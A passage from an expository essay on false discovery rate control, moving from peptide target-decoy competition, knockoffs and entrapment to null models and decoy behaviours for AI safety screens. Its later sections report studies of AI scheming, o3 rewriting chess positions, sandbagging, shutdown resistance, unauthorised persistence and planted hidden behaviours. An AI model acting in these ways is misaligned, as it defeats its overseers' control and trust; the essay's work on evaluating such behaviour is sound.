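Suppose a dataset consists of 30 spectra from one peptide missing from the database, and all 30 match the same wrong sequence. Half the time, this sequence is a target. The 30 spectra then produce 30 target wins and no decoy wins, so the estimated FDR is 1/30 and all 30 false matches pass at the 5% threshold. The true FDR is again at least 50%, even with 1 added to the decoy count, because a single random outcome determines whether all 30 matches are targets or decoys. Researchers avoid this problem by keeping only the best-scoring match for each peptide and controlling the FDR of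 the list of peptides.

He and colleagues tested both points on real spectra from worms and human cells. To know which matches were wrong, they mixed spectra they could identify reliably with others whose recorded mass they had altered to make a correct match impossible. At a target of 5%, the rule with the added 1 controlled the FDR for peptides in both datasets. Without the added 1, the FDR reached as much as 50% when there were few correct identifications, though the two rules differed only slightly when there were many.

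For individual spectra, the FDR was far above the 5% target in the worm data but only slightly above it in the human data. An average of 1.84 spectra matched each wrongly identified peptide in the worm data, compared with 1.05 in the human data. FDR control for spectra therefore depends on how many spectra match the same wrong peptide, which researchers generally don't know beforehand.

### Knockoffs, the general form

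Statisticians developed much the same method to find which of many variables affect an outcome, such as which mutations in HIV make the virus resistant to a drug. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) constructs an artificial counterpart for each variable, called a knockoff, and has the two compete.

The requirement on knockoffs is exchangeability, the property that swapping two items leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. *Panning for Gold* (2016) states it in a general form. If X stands for all the original variables and X̃ for all their knockoffs, then for every subset S of the variables,

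(X, X̃) with the members of S swapped has the same distribution as (X, X̃).

The researcher must also construct the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. A variable that adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide is then indistinguishable from its knockoff in the data.

The researcher fits a model to the original variables and their knockoffs together, which gives an importance score Z for each original and Z̃ for its knockoff. The simplest statistic for comparing the two is W = Z − Z̃, but other formulas are allowed if swapping a variable with its knockoff reverses the sign of W. A large positive W is evidence that the variable matters. For a null variable, one with no effect of its own, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, independent of the signs for all other null variables.

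For a target rate q, the knockoff+ procedure selects every variable with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t > 0 such that

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number of variables with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The estimate is again (D + 1) / T, with knockoffs as the decoys. The guarantee is exact for any number of variables. Barber and Candès proved it for linear models with normally distributed noise and at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* extends it to any relationship between variables and outcome, but the researcher must know how the variables are distributed.

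A decoy can be false and still lead to an underestimate of false matches, as one of Barber and Candès' simulations shows. They created 100 correlated variables, 30 of which affected the outcome, and first made decoys by shuffling the rows of the data. This preserved the correlations among the decoys, much as shuffling whole samples does in a study of gene expression. At a target of 20%, the actual FDR was 45.6% with these decoys and 12.3% with proper knockoffs. The 70 null variables looked somewhat important because they were correlated with the 30 real ones. The shuffled decoys had no correlation with the real variables, so the null variables beat them too often. Barber and Candès therefore construct each knockoff to have the same correlations with the other variables as its original.

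A knockoff can also be too similar to its original. If the two are nearly identical, a variable with a real effect will barely outscore its knockoff, and the procedure will have little power to detect the effect.

There is no comparable proof that shuffled peptides are exchangeable. *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (Etourneau and Burger, 2022) points out that little is known about whether the equal-chance assumption holds, and that filtering candidates by mass can violate it. Some software also awards ties to the target, which makes the chances unequal. A database may also contain real peptides that closely resemble the true one. A spectrum can wrongly match one of these with a high score, and a randomly shuffled peptide will rarely score as high.

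### How far off can a single list be?

Even when its assumptions hold, target-decoy competition controls only the average share of false discoveries. Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, ran it 900 times on data from a known mixture of 18 proteins, aiming to keep that average at or below 5%. The share of false discoveries averaged 4.7%, but in some runs it was well above 5%.

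Their alternative procedure limits the chance that the false share of a list exceeds a chosen level, but it requires a longer minimum list. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of the discoveries are false, the 80 highest-scoring winners must be free of decoys before the procedure reports anything, compared with 20 for ordinary target-decoy competition. If more than 5% of those 80 were false, the list would contain at least five wrong targets. A wrong match is equally likely to be a target or a decoy, so the chance that five in a row are all targets is 1/32, or about 3%. For researchers who prefer to keep the usual list, *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR* (Ebadi, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides an upper bound on its false share at a chosen level of confidence.

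Some of the variation comes from the decoys, since another random shuffle gives a different list. Etourneau and Burger found competition considerably less stable than methods that estimate the whole null distribution, and they recommend Benjamini-Hochberg for this reason. The instability probably matters most for small datasets. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) found that redrawing the random sequences made only a marginal difference in a large human dataset. In the same data, Benjamini-Hochberg with p-values calculated from decoys yielded substantially fewer peptides than competition.

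Each target can also compete against several decoys. In the simplest version Emery and colleagues describe, a target wins only if it beats all d of its decoys. A false target does so with probability 1 / (d + 1), so the estimate becomes (D + 1) / (d × T). With three decoys per target, a list of as few as 7 discoveries can pass at 5%. Emery and colleagues' methods increased the number of peptides found by up to 50% at strict FDR thresholds.

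All of these methods assign each candidate its own decoys. Some experiments have negative controls but no natural pairs, as in certain CRISPR screens, which disable genes to see what they do. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (Lee, Barber and colleagues, 2026) extends the competition to such cases. Its version of Bonferroni still controls the family-wise error rate exactly, but the FDR of its Benjamini-Hochberg version may exceed the target by a factor for which the paper derives upper limits.

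### Checking the software with entrapment

Commercial and academic search programs add many steps to target-decoy competition. Many use a machine learning model to rerank the matches, and train it on which matches are decoys. If the model learns to tell decoys from other wrong matches, it will rank the decoys lower, and the estimated FDR will be too low.

Entrapment tests a screening tool by adding known-false candidates to its input and counting how many the tool reports. Researchers make these entrapment sequences by shuffling real peptides or take them from a species that cannot be in the sample. The software has labels for the decoys, but it treats entrapment sequences as ordinary targets.

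Wen and colleagues analysed several ways to estimate the false discovery proportion from the count. Let N_T and N_E be the numbers of original and entrapment peptides the software reports, and let r be the ratio of entrapment to original peptides in the database.

The lower bound, N_E / (N_T + N_E), counts wrong matches to entrapment peptides but not to original ones.

The combined estimate is N_E × (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E). The numerator adds N_E / r to N_E to account for wrong matches to original peptides, assuming that wrong matches fall on original and entrapment peptides in proportion to their numbers. On average the estimate is an upper bound, and it is often loose because many of the original peptides may be in the sample and so cannot be false discoveries, whereas any entrapment peptide can.

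The paired estimate, which Wen and colleagues introduced, is tighter. Each original peptide has its own shuffled entrapment partner, so r = 1, and the formula is

(N_E + A + 2B) / (N_T + N_E).

A is the number of reported entrapment peptides whose original partner scored below the cutoff. B is the number whose partner was also reported, but with a lower score. If an original peptide is absent from the sample, it and its partner are equally likely to have the higher score. A therefore estimates how many false originals were reported without their partners, and 2B estimates how many were reported with them. An entrapment peptide that scores below its reported partner is counted only in N_E, because the partner is probably a correct match.

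Suppose a program set to an FDR of 1% reports 1,000 peptides, 8 of them entrapment peptides. Of their 8 partners, 3 scored below the cutoff, 1 was reported with a lower score than its entrapment peptide, and 4 were reported with higher scores. The lower bound is 0.8%, the combined estimate is 1.6%, and the paired estimate is (8 + 3 + 2) / 1,000, or 1.3%. This result is inconclusive, because evidence that the program controls the FDR would require an upper bound below 1%, and evidence that it does not would require a lower bound above 1%.

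A developer who looked only at the 0.8% might announce that the program had passed. Wen and colleagues found this and other mistakes throughout the literature. Only three of the 17 earlier studies they tabulated used entrapment validly. Two of those three also used the lower bound, but with so many entrapment sequences (r of at least 5) that it was close to the combined estimate. Four of the other studies relied on the lower bound, and eight used a formula, (N_E / r) / N_T, that usually comes out too low but can also be too high, so it cannot show that a program passed or that it failed.

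Wen and colleagues checked their own estimates on the 18-protein mixture. For every peptide from the mixture, they added 636 castor bean peptides to the database. Any castor bean peptide on the list had to be an error. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with the count of these errors.

### Three programs that miss their target

Wen and colleagues then tested current software. In data-dependent acquisition, the older technique, the instrument selects and breaks up peptides one at a time. For four established programs that analyze such data, the paired estimates were close to the chosen FDR. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up all the peptides within a range of masses together, so each spectrum is a mixture and harder to interpret. None of the three programs they tested for this kind of data controlled the FDR consistently.

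The table gives the lower bound and the paired estimate for three of the ten datasets, with each program set to an FDR of 1%. A precursor is a peptide with a particular electric charge.

| Program | What it reports | Yeast | Human (Lumos instrument) | Single human cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | precursors | 0.6–1.0% | 0.9–1.7% | 2.3–4.7% |
| DIA-NN | proteins | 1.2–1.4% | 2.1–2.6% | 2.0–3.5% |
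| Spectronaut | precursors | 0.8–1.5% | 0.7–1.3% | 3.8–7.6% |
| Spectronaut | proteins | 1.3–1.6% | 2.0–3.0% | 3.0–5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | peptides | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–1.2% | not tested |
| EncyclopeDIA | proteins | 4.3–5.2% | 6.7–9.1% | not tested |

For peptides and precursors, most results were inconclusive. For proteins, Spectronaut failed on all ten datasets, DIA-NN on seven of ten, and EncyclopeDIA on all four where Wen and colleagues could test it. DIA-NN and Spectronaut had their worst precursor results on the single-cell data, where the signal is weakest. On these data, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more precursors than it would have at an estimated false share of 1%. A program that lets through more errors can therefore look more sensitive in a benchmark that compares only the number of discoveries.

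Some researchers object that checking shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment sequences is circular. If shuffled sequences represent real wrong matches poorly, both will be wrong in the same way. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit. It weakens findings that false discoveries were controlled, because those findings depend on an equal-chance assumption for the entrapment sequences. Findings that they weren't controlled don't need that assumption, because the lower bound requires only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample.

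### Searches in stages

A method can also pass an entrapment test without controlling its false discovery rate. In *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, Yi and Fu (2026) studied two-stage searches, which are common when the database is very large. Their database for human gut bacteria contained nearly 10 million sequences. With so many candidates, some wrong ones will score highly by chance, and a cutoff strict enough to exclude them also loses many correct matches. Researchers therefore run a first search, keep only the proteins with some support (here at least two peptides), and search the spectra again against this much smaller database.

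The first stage removes decoys and targets at different rates. A protein that is in the sample passes easily, while a decoy can pass only if it collects two chance matches. Few decoys are left for the second search, so wrong matches mostly land on targets and the decoy count underestimates them. The first stage removes entrapment sequences for the same reason, so the entrapment check fails too. In 100 simulated datasets where Yi and Fu knew the right answers, ordinary entrapment made two-stage searches appear to control the FDR, even though its estimates did not match the true error rate.

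They solve this by tying each entrapment sequence to a real protein, so that the first stage keeps or discards the two together. The estimates then matched the true values, and showed that filtering targets and decoys separately had pushed the FDR above its intended level. Yi and Fu applied the same principle to the search itself, pooling the evidence for each target and its decoy and keeping both or neither. In two sets of gut samples, this version kept the estimated error rate close to the intended level. At an FDR of 1%, it found 26% and 52% more peptides than a single-stage search.

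## What could serve as a null model for a language model's behaviour?

Shuffled labels and decoys both show researchers what their measurements look like when there is nothing to find. To do the same for a language model, a safety tester needs transcripts from a model that lacks the behaviour but is otherwise comparable. The tester could run the same model again, run an older model, randomise the model's weights, or retrain the model without the suspected cause of the behaviour, and each option tests a different null hypothesis.

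### A second batch from the same model

The easiest option is to rerun the same prompts on the same model with new random seeds, score the new transcripts with the same judge, and compare the two batches. Only the random draws differ, so the null hypothesis that both batches come from one distribution is true by construction.

A second batch of outputs from the same model and prompts is a good check on a statistical test, because any difference the test detects is a false finding. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this check on a test for changes in a model's behaviour, such as how toxic its outputs are. For each of three models, they generated two outputs per prompt with different seeds and ran the test 24 times, with 4,000 samples each time. The false positive rate stayed below the intended 5%.

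Comparing a second batch of runs with the first cannot show that a model has a behaviour, though. A model that deceives users in 30% of runs will do so in about 30% of runs in each batch. If a reliable test finds a difference, the most likely explanation, apart from chance, is that someone changed the model or the set-up between batches.

Rerunning the model also captures only part of the role of chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score A, which depends on the question x and the random seed ε, into two parts:

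Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

A model's score varies partly because another set of questions would have been harder or easier (data noise) and partly because the model answers the same question differently each time (prediction noise). A second batch of answers uses the same questions, so it reveals only prediction noise.

Beam's results for unauthorised persistence show that a tester who judges uncertainty from reruns alone can greatly underestimate it. If Reflection AI dropped no audits, Beam's violation rates in the three scenarios were 0.9, 0 and 0, averaging 0.3. If the same 60 audits were repeated, the new average would have a standard error of about 0.02 and would probably lie between 0.25 and 0.35. With three new scenarios of the same general kind, the standard error would be about 0.3, although three scenarios are far too few to estimate it well.

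### An earlier model as the control group

The closest match to a study of patients and healthy controls is a comparison with a reference model, such as the previous version. The null hypothesis is that the two models behave identically on every prompt in the battery. The permutation algorithm from genomics needs only small changes:

1. Run both models the same number of times on each prompt. Have the judge score every transcript on every behaviour without knowing which model produced it.
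2. For each behaviour, compute the difference between the two models' violation rates.
3. Within each prompt, pool the two models' transcripts and shuffle the model labels. Each transcript keeps all its scores.
4. Recompute the differences, repeat many times, and estimate the false discovery rate from the average count above the cutoff, as in a gene expression study.

Shuffling the model labels breaks the link between each model and its behaviour but leaves the prompts, transcripts and judge's scores unchanged. A transcript in which a model lies to a user may score highly for deception, manipulation and concealment at once. Keeping each transcript's scores together preserves the correlations between these failures, just as shuffling whole tissue samples preserves the correlations between genes.

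Suppose a new model and an old one each run 20 times in each of three scenarios. In the first, the new model commits 20 violations and the old one 16, and neither commits any in the other two. If the tester shuffles the model labels within each scenario, the new model's label falls on at least 20 of the 36 violations with probability 0.053. If the tester shuffles the labels across all 120 transcripts, the probability is 0.28. The overall shuffle often gives one model more than half of the transcripts from the first scenario, where violations are common. In the real data each model has exactly half of them, so this extra variation only makes the difference harder to detect. If the models had different numbers of runs in each scenario, an overall shuffle could also produce false findings.

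Wang reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the models' results by problem lowers the minimum detectable difference to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a paper on a sycophancy benchmark, points out that testing each model separately and comparing the verdicts is not a substitute for testing the difference between them. For Qwen3-4B, it reports an effect of −11.1 points at 16-bit precision (p = 0.0455) and one of −7.8 points at 4-bit precision (p = 0.10). Only the first is significant at the 5% level, but that is not evidence that the two versions differ.

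A test that considers everything a model writes can easily reject the null hypothesis that two models behave identically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check whether companies that host open-weight models have altered them. They simulate the null either by drawing both samples from the reference model or by shuffling samples between the two models. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 failed the test. After a model had been fine-tuned for only 42 steps on programming data, the test could tell it from the original more than half the time, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

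A safety screen should therefore compare scores for specific behaviours. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar permutation test to compare one model's outputs under two prompts, and notes that the test detects only differences that show up in the chosen score. This version is useful for safety testing because the control can be the same model in a scenario without the temptation. For example, a tester could run Beam's persistence scenario with and without the news of the coming shutdown. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then show that the news affects Beam's conduct.

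*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test to screen modified models against their originals. One language model reads paired responses and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then scores how well each new response fits the description of one model or the other, without being told which model wrote it. Pope and colleagues keep the hypotheses that pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

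They generated 135 hypotheses for each of three modifications, one for each of 135 personality traits and attitudes:

- Training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one produced 108 confirmed differences on average. Many were improvements, since the modified model rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight.
- Editing ten facts in a model produced 41. The edited model drifted into unrelated topics such as Albania and the Soviet Union, which were connected with the edited facts, and was more willing to justify harm or deception.
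- Making a model forget the Harry Potter books produced none. But on another set of prompts, which asked the model to complete factual texts, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, and the modified model gave more incomplete and incorrect answers.

A confirmed difference can therefore be good or bad, and finding no difference is reassuring only about the prompts tested. Pope and colleagues add that their method examines typical outputs and may miss rare failures. A hypothesis is confirmed if it helped to tell the models apart, so parts of it may still be wrong.

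The most serious weakness of a reference model in a safety screen is that it may have the same fault as the model being tested. If both models deceive users in 30% of runs, the null hypothesis is true and even a perfect test will find no difference. This could easily happen, because developers train many language models on similar data with similar methods. A comparison with an earlier model can show that a new version is worse, but the tester needs separate evidence about the earlier model to conclude that the new version is safe.

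### A network with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They analysed the scans with standard methods but deliberately did not correct for the thousands of locations they tested, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research into the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem, and proposes networks with random weights as a null model.

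The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, at an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, could also predict the sentiment to some extent, probably because words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment and some of this information survives the random layers.

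The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on N random versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (N + 1).

One possible null model is a random network that has the same architecture as the trained model and receives the same sentences, but has learned nothing. Rejecting this null hypothesis shows that training added something to what the input and the architecture already provide. In a test with 100 random versions of BERT and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

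A language model with random weights is a demanding standard for a probe but a very weak one for conduct. It produces meaningless strings of word fragments, so it cannot mislead a user or copy itself to another computer, and a sensible judge would give it a violation rate of zero in every scenario. If 100 random networks all score zero, a trained model with one violation in 80 runs gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The comparison then tests little more than whether the model ever shows the behaviour, and harmless skills such as writing a polite email would give an equally low p-value.

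The paper lists milder forms of randomisation, such as resetting some layers or using a partly trained network, and notes that each suits a different question. A version saved before the final stages of training could write coherent text and misbehave, so it would be more useful for comparing behaviour. However, it would still be another reference model, and could have the same failure as the model being screened.

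### Models retrained without the suspected cause

Suppose a developer suspects that a model resists shutdown because its training data included stories about rogue AI. The developer could train several new models without the stories, each with a different random seed but otherwise the same architecture, training procedure and data, and run the same battery of tests on all the models, including the original. The null hypothesis is that the stories made no difference. If the original model resists shutdown more often than nearly all of the retrained ones, the developer has good evidence that the stories contributed. A null result would not show that the model is safe, because the retrained models might resist shutdown just as often for other reasons.

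Researchers have discussed this kind of null most thoroughly in connection with copyright. A writer may want to prove that a company trained its model on their work by showing how well the model predicts the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a proof needs a false positive rate, which depends on how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the text. Outsiders cannot find this out for a large commercial model, since they do not know its training data or procedure and could not afford to retrain it. A developer has the data and the procedure but would still have to pay for the retraining.

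Testing the same model on other texts it never saw can give the wrong false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a training procedure that has a 50% chance of producing a model that predicts a particular text well, even when that text is left out of training. The model never predicts other unseen texts well, so testing it on them would suggest a false positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%. Likewise, a language model may resist shutdown because of an accident in one training run. Researchers can estimate how often such accidents happen by repeating the training, but not by testing the same model on more prompts.

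Randomising part of the data before training takes less compute, because it requires no models beyond the one being tested. If a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, the publisher can later check how well the model predicts that number compared with the other numbers that could have been drawn. If the model did not train on the number, the probability that the number ranks among the top k of M possible numbers is at most k/M. A developer could randomise suspected causes of misbehaviour in a similar way, but only those it had thought of before training.

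### How many null draws does a screen need?

Because of the "1 +" in the formula for p, the smallest possible p-value with N null draws is 1/(N + 1), not zero. Twenty retrained models therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, however badly the original model behaves.

That is below 0.05, but a screen for many behaviours needs much smaller p-values. In the example with 200 behaviours and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.0005 for the top rank, which takes 1,999 null draws. Lower ranks have looser thresholds, so fewer draws can be enough if many behaviours reach the smallest possible p-value together:

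| Null draws | Smallest possible p-value | Behaviours that must reach it for the screen to flag any |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 96 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 20 |
| 399 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 1 |

With 20 retrained models, the screen can flag a behaviour only if the original model scores higher than all 20 on at least 96 of the 200 behaviours.

The limit hardly matters for shuffled labels, because shuffling needs no new transcripts and 40 transcripts from one prompt can be divided equally between two models in about 138 billion ways. Random networks also take fairly little compute. But training 1,999 new versions of a large language model is infeasible.

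The averaging method from genomics avoids the limit because it counts findings and needs no p-values. But its estimate has no exact guarantee, and 20 draws may be too few to make it stable. One retrained model that misbehaves in many ways could account for most of the false findings.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model has memorised a benchmark by checking whether the model assigns the examples a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. A plain permutation test with m shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 1/m. The paper avoids this limit in a different way, by splitting the benchmark into many parts, measuring the difference between published and shuffled order in each, and using a t-test to check whether the average difference is zero. Small, consistent differences can then give very small p-values.

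If a safety tester treats scenarios as the parts and compares the original model with the average of the retrained ones in each scenario, the result can show only that the original model is consistently different across scenarios. That difference might still be due to chance in the original model's training run, and adding scenarios does not make up for having few training runs.

### Which models count as not deceiving?

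In a study of gene expression, researchers create the null by shuffling the labels. They do not have to decide what a gene unrelated to the disease looks like, because random labels make every gene unrelated. No comparable operation removes deception from a language model. The description "this model would not deceive a user" fits many kinds of models, including some that refuse most requests, some that are honest but often wrong, and some that lie only when told to play a character. These models would produce different numbers of apparent violations, and there is no agreed way to weight them.

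The choice of null model can decide the result. Suppose a judge finds 8 deceptive statements in 80 runs. An honest but fallible model whose mistakes look like deception in 3% of runs would produce 8 or more with probability 0.003. If its mistakes looked like deception in 8% of runs, the probability would be 0.31. Both models are honest, but the result looks damning only when compared with the first. Geneticists who simulate a population's history also have to choose a model, but they at least agree on the main processes, such as mutation and recombination.

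In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that much research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, never specifies a null hypothesis. They reject perfect behaviour, which many studies in effect use as the null, because random variation in a model's inputs and outputs can cause lapses without any bad intent. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which lost credibility after Herb Terrace, one of the researchers, checked whether simpler explanations could account for the signing.

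Summerfield and colleagues propose several mundane explanations for apparent scheming. They accept one study's claim that models cheat at chess by hacking the game in the case of OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might have been bad moves. In research on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, experimenters had told the models to give wrong answers, so the models may just have been following instructions.

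Some of these explanations suggest a control experiment. Researchers have told models to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down, and interpreted disobedience as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert while being told that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, conflicting instructions may explain the shutdown result. This would test only one rival explanation, and bad chess moves, factual errors and obedience would each need their own control. A model could also pass all of these tests and still have a fault nobody had thought to test for.

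### Setting a tolerance instead

With a fixed tolerance, the tester doesn't have to choose among these null models, or build or simulate one. If the tolerance is 5%, the binomial test treats every model with a failure rate of 5% or less alike, whether it is honest, timid or incompetent.

Genomics researchers have moved in the same direction. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* calls the usual null hypothesis of exactly zero difference implausible for many genes. Genes influence one another so extensively that a treatment probably changes most of them slightly, and a large enough study will detect even trivial changes. Harrison, Pattison and colleagues (2019) found in *Topconfects* that 13,784 of 17,932 genes in a large breast cancer dataset differed between tumours and normal tissue at a false discovery rate of 5%. The software packages DESeq2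 and edgeR can therefore test whether a difference exceeds a minimum size the researcher chooses.

The smallest violation rate that matters has to be part of the test. *edgeR v4* warns that testing against zero and then discarding small differences can lose control of the false discovery rate. The same problem arises if a safety tester tests whether each violation rate is above zero and then keeps the behaviours with an observed rate above 5%. The error rate then applies to the claim that each behaviour occurs at all, so some behaviours on the list may have true rates well below 5%.

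The tolerance is still arbitrary. In the example of the honest but fallible models, tolerances of 3% and 8% would give the same two p-values, 0.003 and 0.31, so the tester still has to make much the same choice, but it is now a single number that others can see and dispute. Exceeding the tolerance also doesn't show the cause. A model flagged for deception may be lying, or it may be making the kind of mistake that the judge reads as lying.

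Richter and colleagues tried to base a tolerance on data. Their test checks whether the distance between a model's behaviour scores and those of an earlier version exceeds a limit. To set the limit for toxicity, they changed only the sampling settings of Meta's Llama 3, such as how much randomness it uses, and measured a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned the model separately on five groups of ordinary tasks, and the test detected a larger shift in toxicity each time. One of these models, trained on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

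This makes the tolerance less arbitrary, but the tester still has to choose which change counts as harmless. For translation quality, Richter and colleagues used the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, which gave a tolerance of 0.0072. They write that how to set a tolerance for several behaviours at once remains an open question. Testing a battery of behaviours would require a way to do this.

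Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that the right minimum is often unclear in genomics too. They fix the false discovery rate and report, for each gene, the largest minimum at which it would still be on the list. In the earlier example of 200 behaviours, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, the behaviour with 15 violations in 80 runs would stay on the list up to a tolerance of about 7%, and the one with 13 up to about 6%. Readers could then apply their own tolerance, but they would still have to decide how to compare behaviours, because a 6% rate of sabotage is far more serious than a 7% rate of flattery.

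## Could decoy behaviours calibrate a safety screen?

A tolerance allows for chance in the model's outputs, but the binomial test assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge tends to label honest answers as deceptive, the test will flag deception. Decoys could catch such errors, because they go through the same screen as the real candidates and any decoy it flags is a false positive. In a safety battery, a decoy would be a behaviour that the tester knows the model does not have.

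No published safety evaluation appears to use this design in full, so the example below is constructed. It applies target-decoy competition to the earlier battery of 200 behaviours.

### Two hundred behaviours and their decoys

1. For each of the 200 behaviours (the targets), write one decoy of the same length, kind and seriousness, and check in separate runs that the model does not do it. If the target is a subtle bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, the decoy could be a subtle bias towards Uruguay's.
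2. Shuffle the 400 descriptions, give each the same number of runs, and hide from the auditor and the judge which ones are decoys. In the proteomics paper *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025), the search tools likewise did not receive the labels.
3. Score each description, for example by its number of violations in 80 runs. The higher score in each pair wins. Drop the ties, which for a well-behaved model will include many pairs with no violations on either side.
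4. Choose the cutoff as for peptides, by estimating the false discovery rate (FDR) as (D + 1) / T from the decoy wins (D) and target wins (T), and report the target wins above it.

Suppose 24 targets and 2 decoys win with at least 8 violations. The estimated FDR is 3/24, or 12.5%, which is too high if the tester wants an FDR of 10%. Raising the cutoff to 9 violations might leave 20 target wins and 1 decoy win, which lowers the estimate to 2/20, or 10%. The tester can then report those 20 behaviours.

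The extra work that decoys require depends on the battery. Anthropic's judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so adding decoy dimensions to a battery like that would require only extra grading. Those decoys would reveal only the judge's errors, though, because no scenario would be designed to elicit the decoy behaviours. In a battery like Reflection AI's, each behaviour has its own scenarios, so each decoy would need its own too, which would double the number of runs.

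### Ten findings or none

As with peptides, the added 1 sets a minimum length for the list, even if no decoy wins:

| Decoy wins above the cutoff | Target wins needed for 10% | Target wins needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |

Knockoffs have the same problem. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) calls it the "threshold phenomenon" and notes that it occurs even when several p-values would easily pass a Bonferroni correction.

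This is a serious drawback for a safety screen, since a well-behaved model should have few failures. Suppose a model has five of the 200 behaviours and shows each of them in 60 of 80 runs. Bonferroni would flag all five. The competition can flag them only if there are five more target wins, which must come from behaviours the model does not have. The chance that five of these outrank every decoy is 1/32, so the screen flags nothing about 97% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least half of a ten-item list would be false. For a battery of four behaviours, like the one for Beam, the lowest possible estimate of the false discovery rate is 25%, however badly the model behaves.

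The method is so strict because it uses only the order of the scores and whether each behaviour beat its decoy. A behaviour with 60 violations whose decoy has none ranks high, but it still counts as only one win, and a behaviour the model doesn't have would win half the time by chance.

Treating the decoys as one large control group does not help. If a behaviour outscores all 200 decoys, its p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005. When 200 behaviours are tested, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% target flags a behaviour with that p-value only if at least 10 behaviours reach it.

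Using more decoys per target reduces the minimum number of failures a tester can report, as it does for peptides. If each target had to beat ten decoys, the tester could report a single failure at a 10% FDR. More decoys can also increase power. In a simulation with 5,000 variables, *Multiple Model-Free Knockoffs* (2018) found more true positives with several knockoffs per variable than with one, and the FDR stayed slightly below its 10% target.

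But using ten decoys per behaviour means writing, checking and scoring 2,000 decoys. It also makes the method more sensitive to badly chosen decoys. With one decoy, the method assumes that an absent behaviour outscores its decoy half the time, so the real chance can be at most twice as high. With ten, the assumed chance of outscoring them all is 1/11, and the real chance can be up to 11 times as high.

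### Does an absent behaviour win half the time?

The design relies on the equal-chance assumption, which here means that a behaviour the model lacks is as likely to win as its decoy. Testers cannot make decoys by shuffling a behaviour's description, as researchers do with a peptide, so they have to invent them, and poorly chosen decoys can bias the estimate in either direction.

An absurd decoy loses too easily. The judge will easily reject a decoy such as "mentions birds in almost every sentence", but it is more likely to make a mistake on a vague target such as "manipulates the user". If absent targets win three times as often as their decoys, the 3 in 3/24 should be 9, which raises the estimated FDR from 12.5% to 37.5%.

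An experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an idea of how unequal the chances can be. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, studied how readily language models confess to hidden behaviours planted in them, using the 14 behaviours from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). As a control, they trained a copy of Meta's Llama on the answers of a model with no planted behaviour. They asked the copy 50 questions about itself, four times each, and had a judge check the 200 answers for confessions to each of the 14 behaviours.

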